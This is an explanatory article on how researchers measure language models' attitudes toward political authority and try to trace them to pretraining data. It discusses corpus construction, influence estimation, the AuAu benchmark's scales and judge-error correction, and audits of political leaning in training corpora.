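# Tracing language models' attitudes toward political authority to their pretraining data

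## What it means to trace a political attitude to training data

Training data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's outputs depend on the examples it learned from. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text collections of trillions of words. If a user asks a model whether a citizen should obey an unjust order from a lawful government, the answer may be yes, no, or a discussion of both sides that leans toward one. No programmer wrote that answer, and tracing it means finding out which kinds of document in the training text, if any, caused the model to give it.

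A model's attitude to political authority is how far its answers favour obeying leaders and states, punishing people on their behalf, or limiting their power. "Attitude" refers only to this pattern in the answers, whether or not the model holds any beliefs.

### The stages of training

Developers make a language model in stages, the first and by far the largest of which is pretraining. The model receives some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token a little more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given the question about the unjust order, a base model might answer it or continue with more exam questions.

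Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage then used 100 billion tokens selected to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and a shorter stage used long documents. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Next came preference optimization, which makes the better answer in a pair more probable, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check.

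Pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, put Olmo 3's pretraining data at 4.05 terabytes and its fine-tuning conversations at 3 gigabytes. This difference doesn't show that political attitudes come from pretraining, because a small amount of text at the end of training can have a large effect. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) argues that bias about geopolitical conflicts enters in post-training. The stages also overlap in content. About 6% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix is instruction data of the kind more usual in post-training, so even the base model has seen some assistant-style text.

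### How a web corpus comes about

A model's corpus is the collection of text it is trained on, and most of a modern corpus comes from the web. Olmo 3's developers built a corpus named Dolma 3. They started from 104 snapshots by Common Crawl, an organization that copies public web pages in bulk, and extracted the readable text from each page. This produced 252.6 billion documents. Filters then removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages that a classifier did not recognize as English, leaving about 38.8 billion documents.

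The developers then deduplicated the collection. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut long passages that recurred across pages, such as standard headers and footers, and left 9.7 billion. The developers sorted these into 24 topics, including Politics, and divided each topic into 20 tiers of quality.

They adjusted the resulting data before training on it. To choose the proportions of topics, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and kept the mixture predicted to give the best benchmark results. This greatly increased the share of science and software. They also repeated the best-rated pages up to seven times and dropped the worst-rated ones. The final training mix holds 3.87 billion distinct documents, and 76% of its tokens come from web pages.

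Each of these steps affects political tracing. The language filter keeps most Chinese-language state news out of Dolma 3, however much of it is on the web. If a thousand sites reprinted a government statement word for word, deduplication leaves a single copy. When the copies differ slightly, it keeps the one that Common Crawl fetched last, which may well come from a site with no visible link to the government that wrote it. Upsampling, by contrast, adds repetition, so a well-written essay on civil disobedience may appear in training several times. An investigator therefore has to count documents in the mix the model trained on, not in the raw crawl.

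### Why only a few models qualify

Most developers do not publish the mix of data they train on. Many release a model's weights (its parameters), which is enough for others to run the model and question it, but keep the corpus private. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families. None of the 27 "open-weight" releases met its criteria for replicable data or for access to training code, while all 14 "open-source" releases met both. Islam and Zaman note that this split is partly built into the grouping. A more informative finding is that only three of the 41 releases adequately described which subject areas their data covered. So even when a corpus is open, someone other than the developer usually has to find out how much of it is about politics.

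Pythia was an early suite made for this kind of research. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained its 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public English corpus. They trained every model on its data in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each, so a researcher can look up what data a given model had been trained on by a given point. Pythia's models are small and old and have no assistant version, which makes their answers to political questions erratic. Olmo 3 has open data and checkpoints for post-training as well as pretraining, and much of the recent work relies on it.

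The list of fully open model families is growing and includes Marin and K2-V2. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describe newer releases that include data and checkpoints from each training stage. Because developers reuse each other's datasets, these families provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated families would. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 and Marin share seven datasets, and chose to study Olmo 3, Pythia and Falcon2 because the data of those three do not overlap. The composition of the corpora used to train the commercial models that most people use is unknown, so findings from open models apply to them only by analogy.

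### Attribution as a counterfactual

To attribute an answer to certain documents is to claim that the model would have behaved differently had those documents been absent or changed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, write the claim as a difference between two models:

$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}})-B(q;\theta_{\mathcal{D}})\right]$$

*q* is the question, *k* is a training document, and θ with the subscript D is the model as trained. The other θ is the counterfactual model that training would have produced had document *k* been changed. *B* is a number that represents the behaviour, and 𝔼 averages over the randomness of training. Suppose *B* is the probability that the model answers "obey", and removing a document would lower it from 0.40 to 0.35. The influence is −0.05, and the negative sign means that the document had made the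 model more likely to answer "obey".

The definition leaves open what *B* measures, how the document is changed, and how the counterfactual model is trained. Li and colleagues argue that each choice defines a different question, and that methods often disagree because they measure different effects. In an image classifier simple enough for exact calculation, they found that ranking training examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight. For a political attitude, the choice of *B* matters most, because the documents that affect the probability of the single word "yes" may differ from those that affect the tone of a full essay on civil disobedience.

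Applying the formula literally would require one new training run per document. Pretraining Olmo 3's larger model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and there are 3.87 billion documents. Even if those runs were feasible, a useful claim about attitudes to authority would nearly always concern a kind of document rather than a single one. Two runs on identical data differ somewhat by chance, and the effect of removing one sermon would be too small to distinguish from that noise. Documents can also substitute for each other. If sermons and civics textbooks both favour obedience, removing either kind alone may change nothing, while removing both changes a good deal. *Under the Influence* (2026) lists both problems, noise between runs and missed group effects, among the known weaknesses of influence functions, the standard shortcut for estimating a document's effect from a single trained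 model.

A claim about how a model would behave if the sermons were absent from its training data must also specify what, if anything, replaces them. Either the model trains on less text, or it trains on other text that has its own effects. In a study of gender bias, Biderman and colleagues avoided this problem by editing text instead of removing it. They retrained Pythia models with most of the masculine pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of training changed to feminine ones, and the measured bias fell. There is no equally simple substitution for a view about obedience.

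### Presence, agreement and dependence

Attributing a model's political attitude to a kind of document means claiming that the model's answers would change without those documents. In public discussion, people tend to confuse this with the claims that the corpus contains such documents and that their content agrees with the model's answers.

A corpus audit counts documents and records what they say, so it can show that a given kind of text is present in a corpus. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared the Chinese portion of CulturaX, an open web corpus, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Presence alone proves little, since a corpus of billions of pages contains nearly everything, but an audit also measures the proportion.

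Ceron and colleagues measured agreement by scoring pretraining corpora and models' answers on eight policy issues. They found an average correlation of 0.88, which they call "associative rather than causal". This caution is needed because the corpora they examined correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's answers would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own.

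A model's output can also depend on passages that do not agree with it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a corpus of 160 billion tokens for the sources of a model's factual answers. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while a method based on the model's gradients was better at finding passages that moved the model towards the answer. Many of the latter did not state the fact, and some only gave the model more examples of a name or a type of relation. (Chang and colleagues use "attribution" for passages that state the fact and "influence" for the causal effect, the reverse of the usage here.) By the same logic, a dry manual of court procedure might increase a model's tendency to recommend obedience more than an essay praising obedience would.

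Influence functions estimate how much a model's attitude depends on particular training documents without retraining the model. Data ablation tests this dependence by training again with those documents removed or replaced. Waight and colleagues instead added text to a finished model. After further pretraining on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese state, Meta's Llama 2 gave answers more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. This shows that such text can shift answers when it is concentrated and comes last in training, but not whether the state media already scattered through a commercial model's corpus did so. They say that the ideal experiment would alter a large model's training data and measure the effect, but that cost and the secrecy of commercial training rule it out.

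### Authority, left and right, and obedience to users

Most studies of politics in training data measure left-right leaning. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) argue that this misses a separate dimension, which is how political power is organized and what makes it legitimate. Franco's Spain and Stalin's Soviet Union, for example, were at opposite ends of the economic spectrum, but both demanded obedience. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) likewise distinguish authoritarian attitudes from party-political conservatism. They define authoritarian attitudes by submission to authority, aggression that authorities approve of, and attachment to convention.

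The dimensions may still be hard to separate in practice. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that, of the political personas it tested, the authoritarian left was the hardest to elicit from models, for reasons that remain unclear. Finding left-leaning documents behind left-leaning answers shows nothing definite about attitudes to obedience. In the study by Ceron and colleagues, "law and order" was the issue closest to authority, and it showed the weakest stance of the eight issues in both the documents and the answers. The study's correlation of 0.88 should not be assumed to hold for attitudes to authority.

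A model's own obedience is also different from its attitude toward political authority. Assistants follow instructions because post-training rewards it, and an obedient assistant will write a defence of tyrannicide if a user asks for one. Confusing the two can distort a measurement. When Einwiller and colleagues gave 17 models a system prompt (a standing instruction from whoever operates the model) that called for authoritarian views, 15 of them gave more authoritarian answers, even though their training data had not changed. Researchers want to trace the default attitude, which is how a model answers a neutrally worded question with no instruction to lean either way.

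### What might lie behind one answer

Many kinds of document could shape a model's answer about whether to obey an unjust order. State news reports that orders were given and carried out as the normal course of things, and rarely argues for obedience. Legal texts mostly presuppose a duty to comply, though under the Nuremberg principles superior orders don't excuse a crime. Historians tend to admire lawbreakers such as Gandhi and Rosa Parks once their cause has won. In fiction, Antigone buries her brother against the king's command. Forum users argue the question directly, in a format close to that of a chat. The Bible contains both answers. Paul tells the Romans to submit to the governing authorities, and in Acts the apostles say they must obey God rather than men.

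An audit therefore has to record a document's stance as well as its kind, because documents of the same kind can push a model in different directions. The choice of corpus also limits which kinds a researcher can isolate. The Pile draws on 22 sources (*Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, 2024), two of which, Project Gutenberg and Books3, are collections of books. The first version of *Dolma* (2024) had separate sources for public-domain books and social media. Dolma 3 has no book collection in its pretraining mix, so novels and scripture reach it mainly as web pages, which a researcher has to find before testing their effect.

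An investigator first checks that the model's answer holds when the question is reworded, because otherwise there is no stable attitude to explain. The next step is to measure how many documents in the training data deal with authority, what they say, how far they agree with the model, and how many come from governments that control their press. Influence functions can then narrow billions of documents to a list of those that may have shaped the attitude, but their scores need checking before anyone groups the documents by kind and draws conclusions from a pattern. Retraining is the most direct test, but it comes late because it is the most expensive. Researchers have traced the influence of Chinese state media further from corpus to answers than that of any other source. Even there, post-training could explain the attitude instead, and an investigator has to rule that out before attributing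 the attitude to the corpus.

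## Measuring a model's attitude to authority

An attribution method can trace only the behaviour that a researcher measures. Suppose a model tends to pick the last option in a list, and a researcher asks whether it agrees with statements in favour of obedience, always putting "strongly agree" last. The model will look obedient. The documents with the most influence on its answers will probably be quizzes and exam papers, whatever they say about government, and the researcher won't be able to detect the mistake from the influence scores.

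### From the F-scale to right-wing authoritarianism

Psychologists had already encountered the problem of misleading measures when studying people. In 1950 Theodor Adorno and colleagues published the F-scale (F for fascism), a questionnaire meant to identify personalities drawn to fascism. It has nine components, including superstition, cynicism and a preoccupation with sex, and many of its statements have little to do with authority. One version includes questions about whether most people can be trusted and whether Americans have any culture. Einwiller and colleagues recount that critics objected to the quality of the statements and to the scale's statistical properties. In 1981 the psychologist Bob Altemeyer introduced the scale that replaced it. He reduced the nine components to three and called the result right-wing authoritarianism (RWA).

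Altemeyer's first component, submission, is a general acceptance of what people in authority say and do, and a willingness to comply. Aggression is harming a person or group in the belief that proper authority approves of the harm or that it will help preserve that authority. Conventionalism is a strong commitment to a society's traditional norms.

Of the three RWA components, submission and aggression matter most for tracing attitudes to political authority. Conventionalism items cover topics such as premarital sex, nudist camps and the Bible, and a model can give permissive answers on all three without expressing any view on whether citizens should obey the police. Researchers should therefore score the components separately, which is difficult because some RWA items combine several ideas in one sentence. Friedrich Funke's 12-item RWA3D scale (2005) separated these ideas and assigned each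 item to one component. In 2016, Philip Dunwoody and Funke wrote new items, such as "We should believe what our leaders tell us," directly from Altemeyer's definitions. Einwiller and colleagues consider the 2016 scale the best available measure of authoritarianism.

### The AuAu benchmark

AuAu, released in June 2026, applies these scales and others to 17 models from China, Russia, Europe and the United States. Four of the 17 are successive training stages of one small Olmo 3 model, so only 14 are finished models. Einwiller and colleagues questioned all of them in English, using four formats.

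| Format | What the model does | Who scores the answer | Correlation with realistic prompts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed questionnaire | Picks a level of agreement with each of 354 statements | No judge needed | 0.01 (−0.47 to 0.61) |
| Open questionnaire | Discusses the same statements in its own words | Three judge models, which must all agree | 0.65 (0.02 to 0.91) |
| Vignettes | Chooses one of five responses to each of 120 situations | No judge needed | 0.56 (−0.05 to 0.86) |
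| Realistic prompts | Carries out 1,000 political writing requests | One specially trained judge model | – |

The statements come from 15 published questionnaires. Some of these measure authoritarianism itself, and others measure related traits such as rigidity or the belief that the world is dangerous. In one vignette, looting follows a natural disaster and the mayor proposes six months in jail for every looter. The model chooses among responses ranging from strict enforcement to no punishment. The realistic prompts are requests for ordinary writing, such as a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics, and they don't specify a viewpoint.

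The main result is the authoritarian response rate, the share of answers that endorse an authoritarian position, regardless of how strongly. On the open questionnaires, the rate ranged from 15% for YandexGPT 5 Lite to 79% for GigaChat, both Russian models. On the realistic prompts, the highest rate was 7.7%, for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

Einwiller and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop. Realistic requests may give a model fewer openings to express such views, or developers may have trained models to avoid them in ordinary writing. To test the first explanation, they compared 115 requests on riskier subjects, such as corporal punishment and racism, with the other 885. Some models gave slightly more authoritarian answers to the riskier requests, but there was no consistent pattern. Their comparison of Olmo 3's training stages gave little support to the second explanation.

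A model that picked closed options at random would score 44.7% on the questionnaires. Einwiller and colleagues instead take zero as the reference point, because a respondent with no authoritarian leanings would reject every authoritarian statement. That is reasonable for a model with settled answers, but EuroLLM 9B, a European model, gave its most common answer to a closed item only about half the time. On the five questionnaires that separate Altemeyer's components, its closed answers scored 47% for aggression, 38% for submission and 48% for conventionalism, compared with 45% for random choice. These scores are about as consistent with the model having no attitude as with it being authoritarian.

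A model's score can also vary widely with the format. DeepSeek V3.2 endorsed authoritarian aggression in 21% of its closed answers, 0% of its open answers, 48% of its vignette choices and under 1% of its realistic texts. Other models also endorsed it more often in vignettes. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that developers trained models to avoid aggressive statements, and that the vignettes are too unlike the training examples for this to carry over. The scoring may also raise the vignette figures. The second-harshest response to the looting vignette appears to count as authoritarian, although it combines heavy sentences for stealing luxuries with leniency for people who took food, which many readers would call ordinary justice.

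The correlations in the table are across models, so a correlation of 0.65 means that models with more authoritarian open answers also tended to write more authoritarian texts. Closed answers did not predict which models would do so. This is the best available reason to prefer open answers, but it is weak because the estimates come from 14 models, a few outliers could explain much of the effect, and the intervals for open and closed answers overlap widely. When Einwiller and colleagues tried to predict each model's realistic rate from the other three formats, the typical error was 1.3 percentage points, on rates that ranged only from about 1% to 8%. They conclude that precise work still needs the realistic prompts.

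### Correcting for the judges' errors

Thousands of open answers are too many to read by hand, so Einwiller and colleagues used a panel of three language models to judge what each answer endorsed. The models came from the United States, the United Arab Emirates and China, to limit the effect of any one model's cultural bias. The researchers then compared the panel's judgments with 200 answers that two of them had scored themselves. Because the panel flagged an answer only when all three models classified it as authoritarian, it wrongly flagged just 3% of the non-authoritarian answers (its false positive rate, or FPR) but caught only 38% of the authoritarian ones (its true positive rate, or TPR).

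The two error rates make it possible to estimate the true share of authoritarian answers, *p*, from the share the judges flagged, written *p̂*. The judges correctly flag a fraction TPR × *p* of all answers and wrongly flag a fraction FPR × (1 − *p*). Adding these gives *p̂*, and solving for *p* gives

$$p=\frac{\hat{p}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

If the judges flag 10% of a model's answers, the corrected estimate is (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03) = 0.07 / 0.35 = 0.20, or 20%, which is double the flagged rate.

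The correction also magnifies mistakes, because dividing by 0.35 turns each percentage point of the observed rate into almost three points of the corrected one. If the judges' real TPR were 0.30, the same 10% would become 26%, and with a TPR of 0.50 it would become 15%. This is largely why GigaChat's 79% has an interval from 52% to 100%. The formula also assumes that the judges err equally often on every model's answers, and 200 examples are too few to check that for 17 models.

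The formula corrects the overall rate but not the individual verdicts, which creates a further problem for tracing. If 200 of 1,000 answers are authoritarian, the judges might flag 76 of them along with 24 harmless answers. A researcher who computed influence scores for those 100 flagged answers would be explaining the most blatant cases and 24 errors, while missing the other 124 authoritarian answers. For tracing, it is better to have people read a smaller set of answers or to measure something that needs no judge.

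The judge for the realistic prompts did better, with a TPR of 0.58 and an FPR that rounds to zero. But an FPR of 0.4% would round to zero, and false positives would then make up a good part of an observed rate of 1%. Human readers found the task hard too. In a pilot round, the two annotators' agreement was only 0.23 to 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then discussed their differences and raised the threshold for calling a text authoritarian.

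### Other measures and what they miss

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used the F-scale and two measures based on people instead of principles. They had eight models rate 30 F-scale statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1.89 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.03, well below the midpoint of 3.5 and the average of about 3.84 for people in the 1950s. The highest score, 3.86, came from Llama 4 Maverick in Mandarin. The F-scale is dated and allows only closed answers, so these results share the weakness that AuAu found in closed questionnaires.

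For their second measure, FavScore, they asked each model 39 questions, adapted from opinion surveys, about the leaders of 197 countries. Scores run from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). In English, all eight models rated the leaders of democracies higher on average than the leaders of autocracies, by between 0.14 and 0.24. In Mandarin, the gap was smaller for six models and slightly larger for Gemini and Grok. FavScore suits tracing in that a researcher can find the documents that mention a given leader. However, it mixes approval of leaders with assessment of their abilities. For example, one question asks whether the leader can get things done, and a convinced democrat might answer yes about a dictator.

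For the third measure, models name a role model from each of 222 nationalities. In English, 38% of the names were political figures, and a judge model classed 36% of those figures as authoritarian, including Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. For countries under authoritarian rule, the authoritarian share was 67%, which suggests that models often name whoever is most prominent. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that models seem to interpret "role model" loosely. When they added a definition stressing good conduct, the share of authoritarian figures fell, but not to zero. Tracing such an answer would probably lead to encyclopedia biographies, which reveal little about the model's attitude to obedience.

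*The Ethics Engine* (Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, 2025) describes software that gives psychological questionnaires to models under different personas, such as a progressive activist or a social conservative. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh's Neuropolitics Lab used it to process more than 10,000 answers in a study of authoritarianism. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos argue that the range of a model's scores across personas is more informative than any single score. The range indicates what a model can express on request, which can be far from its default. In AuAu's test with an authoritarian system prompt, Gemini 3 Flash's score moved by almost half the length of the scale on the open questionnaires, while YandexGPT 5 Lite's did not move at all.

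They also point to scales of left-wing authoritarianism, which in people correlate with support for censorship and revolutionary violence. Most of AuAu's questionnaires come from the right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) tradition, which measures support for authority together with religion and traditional morals. A model that favoured obedience to a revolutionary government could score low on many of these questionnaires' items.

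### Whether the developer's country matters

In AuAu, a model's country of origin did not predict how authoritarian it was. The three models that stood out with high rates were Grok from the United States, EuroLLM from Europe and GigaChat from Russia. Two other studies seem to contradict this finding about origin.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages (*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, 2024; published in a journal in January 2026). They then showed each description to the model that had written it, in a new conversation, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. American models questioned in English differed clearly from Chinese models questioned in Chinese. The figures the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights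 activists, while those the Chinese models favoured were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Einwiller and colleagues summarize this as evidence that models from authoritarian countries reflect more authoritarian opinions. That goes somewhat further than their study, which measured sympathy for individuals and had no scale of authoritarianism. A model can describe its own country's leaders favorably and still reject unconditional obedience when asked about the principle.

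The conflict with Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik's *Artificial Authority* (2026) is more direct because they did use an RWA scale, along with three other surveys on hierarchy and democracy. They questioned six models in the main languages of their home countries and found that the models' answers were strongly associated with national political culture. The Polish and French models were the most democratic, and JAIS, from the United Arab Emirates, was the least. But each country had only one model, so the study cannot separate the effect of the country from the peculiarities of that model. The ranking is also based on the RWA scores and does not hold on every survey. On five questions about forms of government, JAIS tied with ChatGPT for the most democratic score, and the Polish model came second to last.

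Language probably explains part of the disagreement. AuAu used only English, so it could not detect an attitude that appears only in Chinese or Arabic, whereas Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik changed the language together with the country. Language cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Buyl and colleagues still found differences between regions when they pooled the languages. They also found large differences within countries. Among American models, Grok was more favourable than Gemini to figures associated with national sovereignty and centralized authority, which fits Grok's high rate in AuAu.

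Together, these studies support the claim that a model's origin affects how it portrays particular leaders and dissidents. The evidence that origin makes a model more favourable to obedience in general is much weaker. Knowing the developer's country is a poor substitute for knowing the training data, because a company can build on a foreign model or train on the same web crawl as its competitors. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, since most developers had published too little about how they built their models.

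### Choosing questions for a tracing study

A tracing study should start from open answers and confirm the result on a sample of ordinary writing requests. It should also use pairs of opposed statements, such as "Our leaders know what is best for us" and "Questioning the motives of those in power is healthy for society." A model that agrees with both may simply tend to agree. If a model accepts 70% of pro-authority statements and 60% of their opposites, the 10-point difference is a better estimate of its leaning than the 70% alone, which would suggest strong deference. Pairs are still imperfect because, as Funke noted for people, rejecting an authoritarian statement is not quite the same as holding the opposite attitude.

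Someone should also check by hand which answer to each item counts as authoritarian. AuAu's published item list marks a call for "law and order instead of more civil rights" as reverse-scored on one questionnaire, but marks a nearly identical sentence on another as authoritarian. If the scoring follows the list, rejecting the first sentence counts as authoritarian.

Paraphrases guard against reactions to a particular wording. Each of AuAu's vignette items has ten scenarios, and its questionnaires overlap enough to supply several versions of most ideas. When Einwiller and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the models' average rates barely moved, and the correlation between the two orders was 0.93 for closed answers and 0.73 for open ones. But an average can hide changes on single items, which matter because a tracing study often depends on a few items.

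Repeated sampling shows how consistently a model gives an answer. Einwiller and colleagues asked each questionnaire item ten times with normal randomness. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set the randomness to zero, which makes results easier to reproduce but hides whether the model favours an answer strongly or only slightly. For attribution, the share of samples that favour obedience is more useful than a single answer because it can show a small effect of the training data.

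Even a careful average may combine items that measure different attitudes. Cronbach's alpha measures whether answers to the items of one scale rise and fall together, and psychologists usually want at least 0.7. Across the models in AuAu, the 30-item RWA scale reached 0.80 with closed answers but only 0.47 with open ones. RWA3D, the basis of the vignettes, reached 0.31 with closed answers and 0.51 with open ones. The scales work for people because those who favour harsh punishment also tend to favour obedience, but models may not share that pattern. Tracing a small group of items whose answers do rise and fall together is therefore safer than tracing a total score.

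The questionnaires are also public, so models may have seen them in training. Einwiller and colleagues mention this as a possible source of distorted scores. It could also mislead a tracing study, because the most influential document for a well-known item might be a psychology paper that quotes the item as a symptom of authoritarianism. Rewording the items reduces this risk.

### Questioning a base model

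To attribute an attitude to pretraining, a researcher would ideally measure it before post-training begins, but base models are poor at answering questionnaires. The Olmo 3 base model in AuAu gave no usable answer to 8% of the closed items, 24% of the open ones and 81% of the vignettes. AuAu records these as refusals, but many are probably failures to follow the instructions, which base models have had little training to do. The few remaining vignette answers provide almost no information, since the model's rate for authoritarian aggression on them was 46%, with an interval from 12.5% to 80%.

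One remedy is to put some example questions and answers before the real question, so that the base model continues the pattern. The examples can bias the answer, so they should cover unrelated subjects and include as much agreement as disagreement. Another remedy is to replace the question with the beginning of a sentence, such as "When a lawful government gives an unjust order, citizens should", and compare the probabilities of "obey" and "refuse" as continuations. This method needs no judge, cannot produce a refusal to answer, and works the same way on the base model and the finished assistant.

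Probabilities have their own bias, because "obey" may be the more common word after "citizens should". A researcher therefore needs many sentence pairs, with wording varied so that word frequency does not always favour the same side. Einwiller and colleagues decided against probability-based scoring for their closed questionnaires, following published advice on simulating survey answers, so anyone who uses it should check that the text the model writes leans the same way.

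They say researchers can use fully open models such as Olmo to trace authoritarian tendencies to particular data sources or training stages. In their own work, they compared Olmo 3's training stages but did not try to trace any answers to the training data.

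## Counting political documents and comparing them with the model's answers

After measuring a model's attitude, an investigator has to find out what its training text contains on the same subject. Older methods of content analysis work poorly on a web corpus. Haider et al. (2026) point out that human coders struggle to read even thousands of articles, that keyword counts miss context, and that commercial bias ratings give a whole publisher one fixed score. Recent audits therefore use language models to read the text. The main example is Ceron and colleagues' study of the training data for Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. Of the eight ordinary policy issues it covers, only "law and order" is close to political authority.

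### Drawing a sample

The classifiers in this study took about 24 hours to process 100,000 documents on one processor. At that speed, the 3.87 billion documents in Dolma 3's training mix would take more than a century, so the researchers used random samples. They drew these by reservoir sampling, which produces a uniform sample from a collection too large to hold in memory. The program keeps the first *N* documents it reads. After that, it keeps document number *i* with probability *N*/*i*, replacing a randomly chosen one of the *N* it already has. At the end, every document has the same chance of being in the sample.

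In the first version of the study, which examined the older Olmo 2, Ceron and colleagues tested the method by drawing 100,000 documents and then 200,000. Their classifier labeled 4.1% of the smaller sample and 4.3% of the larger one as left-leaning. Sampling error is a minor problem for shares this large, but it grows quickly for rarer material. If one document in 10,000 defended civil disobedience, a sample of 200,000 would contain about 20 on average, but could easily contain 12 or 28 by chance.

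A uniform sample of documents also does not reflect the mix of text the model learned from. A 300-page treatise counts the same as a two-line comment, although the treatise supplies thousands of times as many tokens. A count of distinct documents also ignores how often highly rated pages are repeated in training.

### Sorting documents by political leaning

Two open models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, classified each sampled document as left, right or neutral. Their instructions were to consider partisan vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), the positions a text takes and the aspects it leaves out. If one model chose a side and the other chose neutral, the document counted as taking that side. If they chose opposite sides, the document received Gemma's label.

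Ceron and colleagues classified, on average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents as left or right, a group they call politically engaged. In Olmo 3's post-training data the figure was 2.46%. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 to one in the pretraining corpora and higher in the post-training data, at about 6.3 to one in the fine-tuning conversations and about 4.5 to one in the preference data.

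"Neutral" covers both non-political documents and political documents that don't take a clear side. When Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, most were about subjects such as programming, medicine and sport. A cluster they labelled "Government and Elections" contained 658 documents (2.2%). A factual report that police enforced a curfew would probably belong in that cluster.

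Ceron and colleagues validated the classifiers on articles from 94 widely read American news outlets. Two people with relevant postgraduate degrees had rated each article from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), and a third had settled their disagreements. Qwen recognized 73% of the right-leaning articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones, while Gemma recognized 68% and 50%. The researchers conclude that they may have underestimated the amount of left-leaning text.

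The opposite error, assigning a side to a neutral document, may matter more. Qwen did this for about 10% of the neutral news articles, and Gemma for 9%. Nearly all pages in a web corpus are neutral, so even a much lower rate would produce many false detections. Suppose that 4% of documents really take a side, and that the classifiers catch 60% of those and wrongly flag 3% of the rest. They would flag 2.4% of the corpus correctly and 2.9% wrongly. The total, 5.3%, is close to the published figure, but more than half of it would be error. The real error rate on ordinary web pages may be far lower than 3%, since a recipe is harder to mistake for politics than a news story is, but accuracy on news articles isn't enough to determine it. The blog hosts BlogSpot and WordPress supplied the most political documents in Olmo 2's corpus.

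News articles are also easy to classify for a model that recognizes their source. *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* (Chun, Choi and Kwon, 2025) found that classifiers trained only to detect bias tended to identify the news source instead. The general-purpose models that Ceron and colleagues used had no such training, but they may well have learned the reputations of famous outlets. In *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024), GPT-4 assigned political leanings to news sites from their web addresses alone, and its labels were slightly further left than those of a rating service. A classifier that relies on such knowledge could do well on the *Guardian* but poorly on an unknown blog.

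Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance without a classifier, by counting pages from outlets whose political leaning they knew. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of those pages in the three corpora that record web addresses. However, 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) were left-leaning, so a corpus with the same number of pages from every outlet would have given nearly the same result.

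### Scoring positions on eight issues

A left-right label is too coarse to compare with a model's answer on a particular policy. The eight issues come from Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, who collected 239 statements from questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. For each document and each issue, a language model first decides whether the text discusses the issue at all. It then decides whether the text supports the policy, opposes it or takes no clear position. The corpus receives one score per issue:

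$$\text{stance}=\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

*S* is the number of supporting documents and *O* the number of opposing ones, so the score runs from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour). The published counts for the Pile, Pythia's corpus, are 1,140 documents in favour of law and order and 1,568 against it. The score is (1,140 − 1,568) / 2,708, or −0.16.

Because neutral documents drop out of the formula, a score near zero can mean either that few people wrote about an issue or that many did and disagreed. The near-zero score for law and order in the Pile reflects disagreement, since more documents took a position on it than on any other issue except "liberal society", which covers civil rights and minority protections.

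Ceron and colleagues describe law and order as the issue with the weakest stance in every dataset except the preference data. Their published table of counts does not quite match this, since restrictive migration policy scores −0.07 in the Pile. Some of the table's columns are still labeled with the names of the Olmo 2 datasets, so the counts may predate the current analysis.

Law and order was also the hardest issue to classify. For each issue, two people labelled 200 documents from a version of Dolma, chosen for their similarity to the questionnaire statements. The researchers tested two classifiers on these documents. On law and order, 69% of each classifier's labels were correct (its precision), compared with an average of about 77%. These figures are rough because no issue had more than 68 documents that took a side. In the 2024 study, three people sorted the original questionnaire statements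 by issue, and they also agreed least about law and order.

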